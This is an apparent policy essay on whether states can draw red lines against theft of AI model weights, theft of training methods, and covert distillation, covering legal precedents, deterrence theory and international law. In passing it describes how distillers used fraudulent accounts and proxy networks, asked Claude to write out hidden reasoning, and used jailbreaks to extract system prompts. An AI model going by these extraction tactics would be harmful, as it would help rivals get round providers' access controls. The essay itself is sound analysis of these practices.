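# Can a red line separate stolen AI weights, stolen training methods and distillation?

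## Weights, training methods and outputs, and what a red line does

A red line is a threshold that a state announces in advance, warning that it will punish anyone who crosses it. American officials and AI companies want rivals, especially Chinese laboratories, to stop taking what goes into their best AI models. A red line would specify which acts will bring punishment, but the best-known accusation so far shows why it is hard to draw.

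On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to develop its own. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that it said rivalled or beat leading American products at a fraction of the cost, and technology stocks had lost almost $1 trillion in value. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, noticed in autumn 2024 that people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek were drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's application programming interface (API). The API is a paid connection that lets outside software send questions to a model and receive answers.

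Bloomberg's sources described the alleged offence as a possible breach of OpenAI's terms of service, or an attempt to get round its limits on how much data a customer may draw. Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customers, and states do not usually retaliate over breaches of those. The accusation did not involve a break-in or a stolen file. Sacks said "I don't think OpenAI is very happy about this," but in the remarks Bloomberg quoted he did not name a rule that DeepSeek had broken.

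### Where a model can leak

To build a leading ("frontier") model, a developer needs a network design (the architecture), a vast collection of text and other data, and a data centre full of specialised chips. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further training, called post-training, makes it better at following instructions, reasoning and using tools. The final numbers are the model's weights, which the developer loads onto servers. Customers send prompts through an app or the API and receive the answers the servers compute, but the weights stay on the servers.

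So a rival might go after the file of weights, the know-how that produced it, or the answers.

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the file that holds a model's weights, by intrusion or through an insider. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said this file takes up several terabytes for today's leading models, which makes smuggling it out "non-trivial but possible". Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, modify it and build on it, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The research organisation RAND (2024) said a thief would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Running a model costs very little next to training one. RAND estimated that running one cost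 under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), for a generation of models in which GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train.

A thief also escapes the owner's supervision. A customer who manipulates a model through prompts may get some unsafe behaviour for a while, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that such a customer never obtains a fully unconstrained copy.

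The owner may not notice that weights have been stolen, because the original file is still there and the evidence lies in the traffic that the copying produced. RAND expected files this large to be easier to monitor than smaller secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though this does not rule out undetected thefts. Once a copy is out, nobody can recall it. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

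Algorithmic secrets are much harder to contain. They include unpublished methods, code, data recipes and experimental results used in building and training a model. Toner observed that such a secret often amounts to a few sentences, and that researchers carry it in their heads when they change employers. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 routes by which this knowledge can get out, and experts at their workshop said that a conversation at a party could be enough. An intrusion may leave traces, as when an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted details of how the company develops its technology, but a conversation leaves none. A subtle training trick may also be undetectable in the rival model that later uses it.

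Stealing a training method also gives the taker something different from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Someone who had learned its core before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards, if they had the chips, data and engineers to train any, but they would not have gained a model to run. An actor without those resources could still sell the secret to one who had them. Nobody can make a rival forget a method, but its value runs out over weeks or years as others discover it independently or find something better.

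Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, names two assets that laboratories must guard, the weights and the algorithmic secrets. It understandably leaves out a model's answers, which laboratories sell. Whether collecting answers is a problem depends on who collects them, how many, and for what purpose. The owner is better placed to notice this than the theft of weights or training methods, because every request passes through its own servers, but it still has to distinguish the collector from ordinary customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt could look harmless, but the activity looked suspicious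 when tens of thousands of variations targeted the same narrow skill.

A rival who has only answers still needs nearly everything else: a model of its own to improve, engineers, chips to train on, and continued access to the source. Chips and access are real constraints. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI. They also said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. An owner cannot retrieve answers that a rival has already stored, but it can cut off the supply. Cutting off access would not stop a thief from using stolen weights. A rival that relies on answers has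 to come back for whatever the next model does better. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, wanted to move the ability of a large network into a small one that took less compute to run.

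Take a network that sorts pictures into categories. For each picture it computes a score for every category and turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, "car". The teacher's probabilities contain more: a small chance that the car is a garbage truck, and a far smaller one that it is a carrot. Those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, so the student learns to match all of them. For each picture, training reduces the loss

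$$L=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's score for category $i$ and $z_i$ the student's. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities $q_i$ equal the teacher's $p_i$. Raising $T$, the temperature, flattens both distributions, so that the small probabilities have more influence on what the student learns.

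Distillation let a small network nearly match a large one on a standard test of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

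A language model does the same kind of sorting at each position in a text, where it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Someone with full access to the teacher can add up the loss above over all positions. A customer who receives only text sees only the token the teacher picked at each position. In the formula, $p_i$ becomes 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the student's probability of writing what the teacher wrote. The student gets less information per token, but its target is the same. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) states that, when $T$ is 1, bringing the student's distribution close to the teacher's in this direction is equivalent to supervised training on samples of the teacher's text.

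Distillation can require few resources. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The most valuable text for distillation is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. OpenAI hid o1's traces from users, but distillers have looked for ways around such restrictions. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

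The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way, with marking rubrics. A laboratory that holds both models can give the student finer feedback by comparing the two models' probabilities at every token of the student's own text, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. Developers increasingly use this "on-policy" method in post-training, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026). The method requires the teacher's token-level probabilities, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, saw no evidence that the Chinese distillers had obtained those from closed American models.

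Distillation is common. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, Anthropic acknowledges that frontier laboratories "routinely distill their own models", and academics distil commercial models for research. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. A threat to punish all distillation would therefore cover much of the industry, including American companies. A narrower red line could cover only covert distillation, in which a company distils a rival's model by using false identities, proxies or other means to evade the rival's access rules.

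### What a threat needs in order to work

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling used the dictionary definition of "deter", "to prevent from action by fear of consequences". A companion chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts deterrence, which makes someone afraid to attack, with defence, which fends the attack off. Better security on a laboratory's servers is defence, while a threat to sanction anyone who breaks into them is deterrence by punishment, which succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat.

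Such a threat depends partly on credibility, meaning how likely the other side thinks it is that the state will act. It also depends on attribution, meaning establishing who did the deed and on whose orders, because a state cannot punish a culprit it cannot identify. Schelling stressed that the other side must also know which behaviour brings punishment and have assurance, meaning the belief that it can avoid punishment by behaving otherwise. For example, a Chinese laboratory that expects to be blacklisted whether or not it distils has no reason to stop.

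The American and Chinese governments have barely begun to address this point. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it did constitute theft. Neither side is reported to have said when distillation would count as theft.

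Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something, such as stop what it is already doing. Compellence is harder because the punisher often has to start the punishment and continue until the adversary gives way, so it must be able to withstand the harm it suffers in the process. A red line against weight theft can rely on deterrence, since no case has been publicly confirmed. A red line against distillation of American models has to rely on compellence, because the practice is already in mainstream industrial use in China.

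### The range of replies

Retaliation here means any penalty that a state imposes in response. The mildest response, banning accounts, comes from companies instead, and OpenAI and Anthropic both do it. Bans have little effect because proxy networks replace each banned account with a new one. Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The US can also indict people. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Ding lived in California, but defendants in China are mostly beyond a prosecutor's reach. The law also fits distillation poorly. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail, and sees more promise in the federal anti-hacking statute where distillers use false accounts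 to return after a provider has cut them off.

The government can also act without a court. Exports to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence, which the department usually refuses. Listing is a serious penalty for a laboratory that depends on American chips, but it also affects diplomacy. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the White House held back from listing DeepSeek in 2026 to avoid inflaming tensions with Beijing. Financial sanctions go further, because they can freeze a company's assets and cut it off from banks and business partners. Sokhansanj expects them to work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

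Responses more severe than sanctions include cyber operations against the offender's systems and, at the extreme, force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses both, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, but as responses to a rival's bid for dominance in AI. A government that wanted to use them over a stolen model would first have to argue that the theft amounted to such a bid.

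## The case for retaliating only when someone breaks in

The narrowest red line would cover only theft from inside a laboratory. A state that drew it would retaliate when someone copied secret files from an AI company's systems, but would leave distillation to the companies and the courts.

A break-in is a distinct act that happens on particular servers on particular days, and most countries' criminal law forbids it. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret does not sell copies, so a rival who has one cannot claim to have bought it. Distillers, however, use a service that the laboratory advertises and sells, much as other customers do. A government that wanted to punish them would have to decide how many prompts are too many and tell foreign laboratories the limit.

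There is also a precedent in the 2015 agreement between the American and Chinese governments not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals intellectual property for commercial advantage. Beijing has therefore accepted, at least on paper, that hacking for trade secrets is off limits, but it has accepted nothing similar about distillation. According to HCSS's *Responding to Chinese Economic Espionage* (2021), a case study from a Dutch security think tank, Chinese cyber espionage fell significantly after the agreement, though China had less reason to keep to it once relations with Washington soured.

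### Whether distillers take anything the owner has a right to

Sokhansanj has made the most detailed legal argument that distillation is not "model theft". A distiller never sees inside the model, so "model theft" could only mean taking the developer's intellectual property by learning enough from the model's answers to approximate its behaviour. Sokhansanj asks which intellectual property that would be.

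Copyright protects a developer's code, but a distiller never receives the code. The distiller does copy the model's answers, but American law does not recognise an AI system as an author and protects AI-generated text only when a human contributed enough to it. Sokhansanj opposes changing this, because laboratories would then control what other people did with text the laboratories had not written.

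Patent law is no better suited to distillation. Training a student model on a teacher model's answers does not by itself copy a patented implementation or let the student's developer carry out a patented method, and the leading laboratories have not claimed that it does.

Trade secret law comes closest to covering distillation. It protects information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, which includes much of what goes on inside an AI laboratory. But the laboratory sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. The best counter-argument is that someone who runs thousands of proxy accounts can learn more about a model than any ordinary customer could. Some distillers have also allegedly used jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, to extract the hidden instructions that guide its responses. Sokhansanj replies that distillers are still getting the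 kind of answers a legitimate user could get.

One American case tests that reply. Compulife sells software for comparing life-insurance quotes, and anyone could look up quotes on a public website. Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024) recounts that a bot collected millions of them, and that Compulife alleged its competitors used the data to generate quotes on their own sites. The trial judge first ruled that publicly available quotes could not support a trade secret claim, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2020. In Proskauer's summary, the appeals court held that looking up quotes by hand would generally be proper, but that using automated tools to take large parts of the database could count as "improper means". According to Stanford Fair Use's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*, the trial court then found that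 the defendants had misappropriated a trade secret by scraping, and awarded compensatory and punitive damages.

Sokhansanj treats Compulife as the outer limit of trade secret law, and thinks distillation falls outside it because the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. But distillation resembles Compulife more closely than this brief treatment suggests. In both, a company uses machines to collect answers that anyone could have obtained one at a time, then competes with the company that supplied them. AI companies' terms also forbid distillation by rivals, whereas the Compulife website had no user agreement at the time.

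Distillation still differs in an important way from the scraping in Compulife. Compulife's quotes came out of its secret database, so a bot that collected enough of them ended up with a partial copy of it. Collecting 16 million of Claude's answers does not reconstruct any part of its weights file. The student model ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour. A court could decide that the behaviour is itself the secret, but that would extend the Compulife ruling considerably. Sokhansanj mentions one recent suit that alleged trade secret theft through jailbreaking, but it settled before a court reached the merits.

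He allows an exception. If distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning traces, the internal logs of its work as an agent, or its token-level probabilities, they would be taking something the laboratory withholds. As of July 2026, he saw no evidence that this was happening.

The Economic Espionage Act allows criminal charges for trade secret theft, and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act allows sanctions. Sokhansanj also warns against stretching the definition in those laws to reach Chinese distillers, because he expects that American companies would eventually use the wider definition against one another.

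Sokhansanj's argument supports drawing the line at break-ins, although he does not propose a red line himself and would still let prosecutors use computer fraud law against some distillers. Property law also does not settle what a state may treat as hostile. The US, for example, refuses to sell advanced chips to many Chinese buyers whom nobody accuses of theft. Still, he does show that a government could point to a violated property right to justify retaliating after a break-in, but not after distillation.

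### Weights alone, or anything taken by hacking

One version of the break-in line protects only weights, and the other also protects algorithmic secrets when someone hacks in to get them.

The weights-only version defines the offence by the thing taken. A laboratory has few leading models, so a government could list the files it cares about. Whether someone has copied one of them is a yes-or-no question, and anyone who has the complete file has all the model's capabilities. The offence is the same whether the thief is a hacker abroad or a bribed engineer with a valid password.

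The US government has already written a definition of this kind. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a rule on the spread of advanced AI, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule added an entry to the list of controlled exports, ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, which the Bureau would refuse by default, with an exception for companies from 18 close partners that met its security conditions.

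The Bureau said it chose to restrict weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than the weights are to train. Those other parts are of little use without the weights, and training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The Bureau also feared that a single leak would be permanent. The same rule placed no new restrictions on API access, which distillers use.

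The rule is an incomplete model for a red line because an export control binds the owner of the weights, not a thief. It defined what to protect but contained no threat against anyone who stole it. Its drafters also thought that training methods deserved protection. The rule's security standards for overseas data centres put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-confidentiality class as weights, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

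The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. It did not discuss the control on weights, which was abandoned with the rest of the rule. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had ordered its staff not to enforce the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported the same in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The control on weights, ECCN 4E091, therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations,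 though the government had said it would not enforce it.

The second version of the break-in line punishes any hack into a laboratory, whatever the hacker takes. It fits the 2015 agreement better than the weights-only version does, because that agreement covered stolen intellectual property in general. Under the weights-only version, an intruder could take a laboratory's entire training code, leave the weights alone and face no retaliation. A government that finds an intruder in a laboratory's network also may not know for months which files the intruder took or was looking for.

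But many algorithmic secrets leak without any hacking. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants a training method that an American company has described in an internal memo. It could pay hackers to copy the memo or hire the engineer who wrote it. It might learn the same thing either way, but only the hack would cross the line, so a laboratory that feared retaliation would have good reason to hire the engineer instead.

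If the US extended the red line to recruitment, it would be threatening another country because people had changed jobs. American laboratories hire from one another all the time, and nobody can cleanly separate a former employer's secrets from an engineer's own skill. Theft is easier to show when an employee copies files before leaving, as Linwei Ding did at Google, because the copied files are evidence. But a red line is a threat against a state, and the state may have had nothing to do with the copying. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre's legal analysis of a hypothetical spying campaign, explains that an insider's conduct counts as a foreign state's only if the insider acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

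Supporters of the wider version can answer that a new hire brings only what they remember, while a hacker can take a whole archive. That difference matters for code and experimental results, but much less for an insight that fits in a few sentences.

### What international law allows

Drawing the line at break-ins is appealing partly because domestic law already recognises intrusion as a wrong. International law mostly does not, and this affects how a state may retaliate.

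A state can lawfully retaliate without force in two ways. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that is legal even if the other state has done nothing wrong, such as expelling diplomats or refusing trade that no treaty requires. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, such as disabling another state's servers. It is lawful only if the other state broke international law first and the purpose is to bring that state back into compliance. The US could therefore answer weight theft with countermeasures only if the theft itself broke international law.

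Spying alone usually doesn't break international law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of how that law applies to cyber operations, holds that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes that passage, along with an American statement on military cyber operations that takes the same view, even where the spying involves some "virtual intrusion into foreign territory". According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that no special customary rule prohibits economic espionage either.

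A victim therefore has to find another breach, most likely a violation of its sovereignty. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, sorts governments into three camps on this question.

The first camp, led by France and the African Union, holds that a state violates another's sovereignty whenever it accesses computer systems on the other's territory without authorisation, even if it does no damage. Under this rule, it is plainly unlawful for a state to hack into a foreign laboratory and copy weights. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and applied it to industrial espionage.

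The second camp, which includes most Western governments, follows the *Tallinn Manual*. Its members accept that sovereignty is a binding rule, but they find a violation only when an operation causes physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. Copying weights leaves the original file intact and the company's servers running, so it causes no damage or loss of functionality and is hard to notice. Running a commercial chatbot is not a function of government, so the theft doesn't meet the third criterion either.

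The third camp wants to keep its freedom to operate in other countries' networks. The UK does not accept that sovereignty is yet a rule that a cyber operation can breach. It relies on the older ban on intervention, which requires coercion, and stealing a file does not force a government to decide anything. The US has said that cyber operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances" without committing to a rule on sovereignty. Kurosaki links both positions to the two countries' own intelligence work abroad, which a strict rule would also prohibit.

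As a result, the US has no clear basis for calling the theft of its companies' weights unlawful, and so no clear basis for countermeasures. It faced the same problem in 2015, when hackers took background-check records on more than 21 million people from a US government office. American officials suspected China of directing the hackers. A former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work".

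Kurosaki thinks that attitude is harder to defend for weights. He argues that personnel files contain information about a state's capabilities, while weights are the capability itself, so a state that loses its weights loses the capability. This overstates the loss. As Kurosaki notes when he applies the effects test, a company can still run its model after someone copies the weights. The company loses exclusive use, which can be very serious, but the effects test doesn't measure that kind of loss.

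Kurosaki also expects the law to move towards the first camp as more governments come to regard AI systems as national assets. The best evidence for this is the position of the African Union, which represents 55 states. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) agrees with the Union, but notes that most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts do not. Customary law depends on what states do as well as what they declare, and the states that spy most have shown little sign of stopping. Kurosaki says Washington's legal position is in tension with its policy of treating weights as a security asset, but he does not urge it to change sides.

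The thief's location also matters legally. In its hypothetical case, CCDCOE concluded that a diplomat or a directed insider who spies while on the victim's territory may violate its sovereignty, but that a military unit hacking from its own country does not violate it on that basis. An engineer in San Francisco who copied weights on Beijing's orders could therefore give the US a better legal case than a team of hackers in Shanghai, which is the opposite of what a red line built around hacking needs.

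Even if the US joined the first camp, it would have to meet conditions before and during any countermeasures. The victim has to prove its case, and international courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence". It must call on the other state to meet its obligations, and end the countermeasures once that state does. If it has blamed the wrong state, it may itself have broken the law. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* points out that countermeasures are typically unavailable because the spying may be over by the time the victim is ready to respond. The theft of a weights file, for example, ends when the transfer does. The US could argue that the thief still has a duty to delete the copy, but it would have no way to check.

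In practice, this leaves the Entity List, financial sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges. Kurosaki notes that the United States has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers for a decade, starting with the indictment of Chinese army officers in 2014. These measures rest on domestic law. Allies can act under their own laws too, but their separate actions would not amount to a joint finding that the theft was illegal, which Kurosaki thinks any stronger collective response would need.

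None of these measures requires the other side to have broken international law first, so the US could also use all of them against distillers where US statutes allow. Under Washington's current legal position, the US therefore has no stronger response to a break-in than to distillation, and the case for drawing the line at break-ins has to rest on the line's clarity.

### A fictional theft

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a government reacts much as it would under the weights-only version. The scenario is a story by forecasters, so it is evidence only of how people who think about these risks expect a crisis to go.

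In the story, Chinese spies have been stealing algorithmic secrets from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, for years, and the United States has not retaliated. Russia steals them too, but has no comparable AI project to use them in. China's leaders also want the weights. They believe they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so they debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that can hack nearly as well as the best humans. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the Chinese company that now has the model.

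The attacks do no serious immediate damage. China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

The threshold in this story is clear enough that everyone in Washington knows the theft calls for a response, which years of leaking secrets had never established. But the retaliation neither recovers the weights nor stops DeepCent from using them. It would also be hard to justify legally. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, successful sabotage would violate China's sovereignty because it would do damage, but the theft that provoked it would not have violated America's.

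The debate among the Chinese leaders points to another weakness. If the penalty is the same for stealing any model, a thief who expects to cross the line only once should wait for the most valuable one. A government could threaten heavier penalties for stealing more capable models, but it would then need a way to rank them by capability.

### Whether the line permits everything else

Critics of the break-in line object that it would make everything short of a break-in look permitted. A laboratory could run tens of thousands of false accounts, collect millions of answers and recruit a competitor's research team, knowing that the US had announced it would retaliate only for a break-in.

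Defenders reply that an act can be forbidden without being grounds for retaliation between states. Fraud is a crime, but governments do not sanction one another over most of the frauds their citizens commit across borders. Companies can close distillers' accounts and sue where they have a claim, and prosecutors can bring charges where distillers have broken the law. To help companies close these accounts, Sokhansanj suggests that the government create a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that competing laboratories could warn one another about suspicious accounts and proxy networks without fear of prosecution for collusion. An existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information might be enough, but when he wrote, Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026.

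This works well against an American start-up with a bank account and an office. It works much less well against a laboratory in Shanghai or Beijing, which can replace banned accounts through a proxy network and ignore an American judgment. For those laboratories, the case for drawing the line at break-ins depends on the factual claims that companies can make large-scale distillation slow and expensive by themselves, and that what still gets through is worth far less than a stolen model.

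The reported delay to Z.AI's next flagship model gives the first claim some support. On the second, Sokhansanj says nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to the most advanced models. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether it carries over or strips away a model's safeguards. He accepts that stronger measures could be justified if the study found that distillation poses a meaningful safety risk.

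## The case for retaliating against fraudulent access

A state could instead base its red line on how a rival gained access, regardless of what the rival took. It would punish a laboratory that forged identities, hid behind proxy networks or kept coming back after a ban, but it would not punish distillation itself.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the US should be ready to sanction Chinese laboratories for "industrial-scale fraud", but not for distillation. He is a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and used to advise the State Department. He wrote after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and a White House official accused the company of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model.

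### Fedasiuk's argument

Fedasiuk first argues that distillation cannot be the offence. Every AI laboratory distils, and no government could enforce a ban, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. Even if a ban worked, it would protect two or three leading laboratories and harm every other developer. He also thinks Washington overrates how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on swarms of AI agents as homegrown. Stopping covert distillation would therefore slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

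He objects to the deception. Breaking a user agreement is usually a matter for the civil courts. But when a company invents identities, builds infrastructure to avoid detection and systematically gets around security controls, he thinks federal laws on computer fraud and wire fraud apply. A government could then punish the company without deciding whether it is wrong to train on answers from someone else's model.

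Fedasiuk goes further and calls this conduct trade secret theft. In his view, the secret is the model's behaviour across millions of conversations, which an outsider can extract only by collecting answers systematically and at scale. Sokhansanj would reply that each answer is of the kind the laboratory sells to any legitimate user.

The disagreement matters because Fedasiuk wants the "theft of American trade secrets" to trigger sanctions. He distinguishes theft from technical achievement, so a laboratory that trains on the open internet, or distils from openly released models, should have nothing to fear. That gives Chinese companies some of the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs, since building a good model would not be an offence. But the word "theft" makes his proposal harder to apply than it has to be. To prove trade secret theft, the government would have to win an argument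 about property that it could well lose, whereas it could prove fraudulent access just by showing the false identities and the evasion.

He also wants an independent body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to check the evidence, which has so far come from the accusing laboratories' own investigations. That body would learn to verify a distillation campaign and to distinguish it from training on openly available data. The government could then use the Entity List, financial sanctions or restrictions on American cloud services. None of these would recall a model that a Chinese laboratory had already released, so their purpose would be to deter the next campaign.

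Fedasiuk argues that a laboratory wanting the government to treat its outputs as strategic assets should verify its customers and watch for suspicious behaviour, with sanctions as a backstop. He calls the laboratories' APIs "embarrassingly porous" and points out that hobbyists on Discord, a chat service, got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release.

Critics note that Anthropic itself trained on pirated books. He answers that authors could sue Anthropic in an American court, and that it paid $1.5 billion to settle, whereas no court could make Moonshot pay.

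Fedasiuk worries that Chinese laboratories turn American research spending into free models that undercut American companies abroad, and that these models may contain hidden vulnerabilities or expose users' data to Chinese intelligence. A model distilled through honest accounts would do the same harm, so punishing only fraudulent access would leave some harmful distillation unpunished. That doesn't defeat his proposal, since laws often deal with a harm by punishing the part of it that is easiest to define.

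### When logging in becomes a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Distillers usually log in with working accounts, so it is unclear whether they do either.

The leading case concerns Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to search a police database for licence-plate information. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they have a right to see. Justice Barrett warned that the government's broader reading would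 criminalise even "using a pseudonym on Facebook", according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

A customer who trains a rival model on a laboratory's answers has therefore probably not violated the Act, even if the terms of service forbid it. The terms restrict what the customer does with the answers, and the customer had a right to receive them. Giving a false name may not violate the Act by itself either. The Court left open, however, whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

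Evading a ban is more serious. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the conduct of Power Ventures, a small social network that sent promotions through its users' Facebook accounts with their consent. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held that Power began violating the Act only when it continued after receiving the letter. Breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough, and neither would dodging the block, because a blocked user may not know that the block was meant for them. This precedent became less secure soon after Van Buren, when the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider another decision about whether such a letter can end a user's authorisation.

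The Second Circuit's *USA v. Cuomo* (2025) describes more elaborate evasion. Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. Employees opened accounts on New York State's public website and started unemployment claims in the debtors' names, because the system would then show each debtor's most recent employer. They disguised the company's internet address after the state blocked it, and when the state added identity questions, they looked up the answers in a commercial database.

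Cuomo argued that anyone could open an account on the website, but the appeals court upheld his conviction. Opening an account took only a name and an email address, while the employment records were behind a further check that required a social security number.

Sokhansanj cites the Cuomo case in support of using the Act against banned distillers who return. The comparison is imperfect, because Cuomo saw records meant only for the people he impersonated, while a distiller with a false account gets the same kind of answers as everyone else. The case still suggests that laboratories could strengthen their legal position by checking customers more carefully. If anyone with an email address can sign up, opening a false account resembles completing the first step on New York's website, which was open to anyone. A customer who has to forge an identity document has bypassed a check much more like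 the one Cuomo evaded.

Wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property by false pretences over electronic communications, so prosecutors don't have to show which parts of a computer were closed. A conviction carries up to 20 years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes a painting contractor who won public contracts in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, then used that business only to pass along invoices. The painting was satisfactory and the state suffered no net loss. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions, because tricking someone into a deal can be fraud even if they get their money's worth.

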